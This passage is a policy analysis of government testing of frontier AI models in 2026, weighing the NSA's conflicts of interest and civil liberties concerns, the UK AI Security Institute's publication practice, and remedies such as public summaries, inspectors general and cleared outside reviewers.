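Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event in August that the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use that access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government computers or testing it for security. It cites New York Times reporting that the agency's staff were using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

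The NSA has a stake in the threshold for covered models that it helps set. Developers may offer it early access to any model above the threshold, so a lower threshold could give it access to more models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

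The NSA might also become too lenient. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute, so its leaders know that restricting a dangerous model can interrupt their own work. But an agency that depends on a model has a strong reason to learn the model's faults. The NSA can also get models by contract, which makes a 30-day test copy less tempting.

Most other hosts would also have a conflict of interest. In spring 2026 the Trump administration considered having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Pentagon buys AI and was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

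| Host | Other interest | What outsiders might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Uses models for spying and defence | It keeps useful flaws secret or labels too many models |
| Pentagon | Buys models | It treats an uncooperative supplier more harshly |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI | Promotes American AI | It plays down faults in American models |
| Energy Department | Builds its own models | It copies developers' methods |
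| An agency checking its own AI | Wants the savings | It overlooks errors that would force it to stop |

An agency with a conflict of interest may still produce correct findings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI kept testing models after the Trump administration took it over, though people had expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Published results let outsiders see whether a conflict has affected the work. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the tester has something to gain, as the NSA does.

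### The civil liberties objection to the NSA

The NSA intercepts communications, and a capable model could help its analysts read and sort far more of them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised the programme. The public learned of it only through a leak, so civil liberties groups have reason to distrust private assurances. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

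Testing could make the problem worse, because the safeguards that developers remove for testers may include refusals to help with surveillance. If the NSA kept such a version after the test, it would have a tool that the developer might have refused to sell it. The framework may forbid this, but the public cannot check. The government could publish a rule that requires the agency to delete test copies and bars its intelligence staff from using them, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

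Kosiba said people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI obeyed the law. Such checks are a useful safeguard against a model's mistakes, but the people doing them would work for the agency. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could check from outside if it had enough members to open an inquiry.

Defenders of NSA testing reply that only an intelligence agency knows enough to judge some dangers. They can add that without a testing role, the NSA would still buy AI models and use them for surveillance. Both points are sound, and they justify giving the NSA the tests that depend on its secrets, but not letting it decide alone what the public learns about the programme.

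### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI also works with an intelligence service but publishes much more about particular models. When it announced in December that OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy, it named the models, reported their success rates and costs, and explained how the test differed from a real attack, without giving attackers a working exploit.

The institute does not publish everything it learns, or not immediately. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the institute released what it called its "first public analysis" of how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking. The analysis drew on internal tests from 2025. AISI said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open model at hacking when it came out. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through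 most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital can use the gap to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities.

Some of the institute's findings reach the public through the documents that developers publish with new models. This avoids the institute breaching confidentiality, but it lets the developer choose which findings to include and how to describe them.

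The British approach depends on developers' goodwill as much as the American one does. But OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and publish a result that many people would find alarming. That is good evidence that developers will tolerate more openness than the White House offers, though OpenAI may have liked the attention to its model's abilities.

### Deciding finding by finding

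One programme could handle both secret and public findings if its staff decided separately for each finding what to publish. Of the three results from Northlight's model, testers should keep the hospital flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and could then publish a short description, as security researchers often do. They could publish the finding of bias against certain names immediately, because readers could not use it to attack anyone. They could also immediately publish the model's success at claims work, leaving out any of Northlight's trade secrets.

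Some findings about rights also need protection. A test of an intelligence agency's watchlist software might reveal whom the agency watches, and a study of benefit claims contains people's medical records. Statisticians already protect records like these by publishing totals and removing details that identify anyone.

Under S. 2938, all the programme's tests would be classified. If the bias team worked on the same secure computers as the security team, an official would have to review its findings before anyone could take them out of the building. Without a deadline for that review, a finding might wait for months while employers used the model. Congress could set a deadline and make publication the default for findings on rights and jobs.

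### Remedies and how they have worked

A public summary with a classified annex is the simplest remedy. The five senators asked for their answers in this form. The Government Accountability Office often publishes versions of sensitive reports with the secret details removed. CAISI's reports on Chinese models come close to this, giving scores and explaining the methods without printing the exploits. But the agency writing the summary chooses what to include, so someone outside the testing team needs to compare it with the annex.

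Inspectors general could check whether the NSA had treated developers equally or misused test copies. They work inside departments but report to Congress, and those who oversee intelligence agencies can read classified files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in secret applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The public could read most of the report, with some passages blacked out. That inquiry took more than a year and a half, so a similar one would be too slow to correct a test within 30 days. Inspectors' independence is also less secure since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

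Outside reviewers with security clearances could work faster. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. But they do depend on government sponsors, and the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, sponsors several of them. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at challenging the NSA's motives.

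The secret US court that oversees intelligence surveillance offers a precedent for bringing in reviewers who are meant to disagree. Since 2015 it has been able to call on security-cleared outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. The judges generally decide when to do so, which limits the lawyers' influence. A testing programme could avoid that limit by giving a security-cleared civil liberties reviewer the right to see every evaluation.

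Publishing rights findings separately has the best record. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition listed error rates for named developers' algorithms, so a police force could compare products before buying one. Developers kept submitting algorithms to later rounds of testing. The same approach would suit tests of bias in frontier models, but no American agency now has the job of running them. Statistical agencies already publish their labour market figures.

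Letters and a lawsuit, the two remedies tried directly against the secrecy of 2026, had produced little by early December. Budd's letter had drawn no public reply, and Protect Democracy had received 132 mostly blank pages and a refusal. Congress has stronger means. It could make CAISI's funding depend on regular public reports, or require the NSA to show its full results to the intelligence committees and publish the number of models tested, models labelled and developers who objected.
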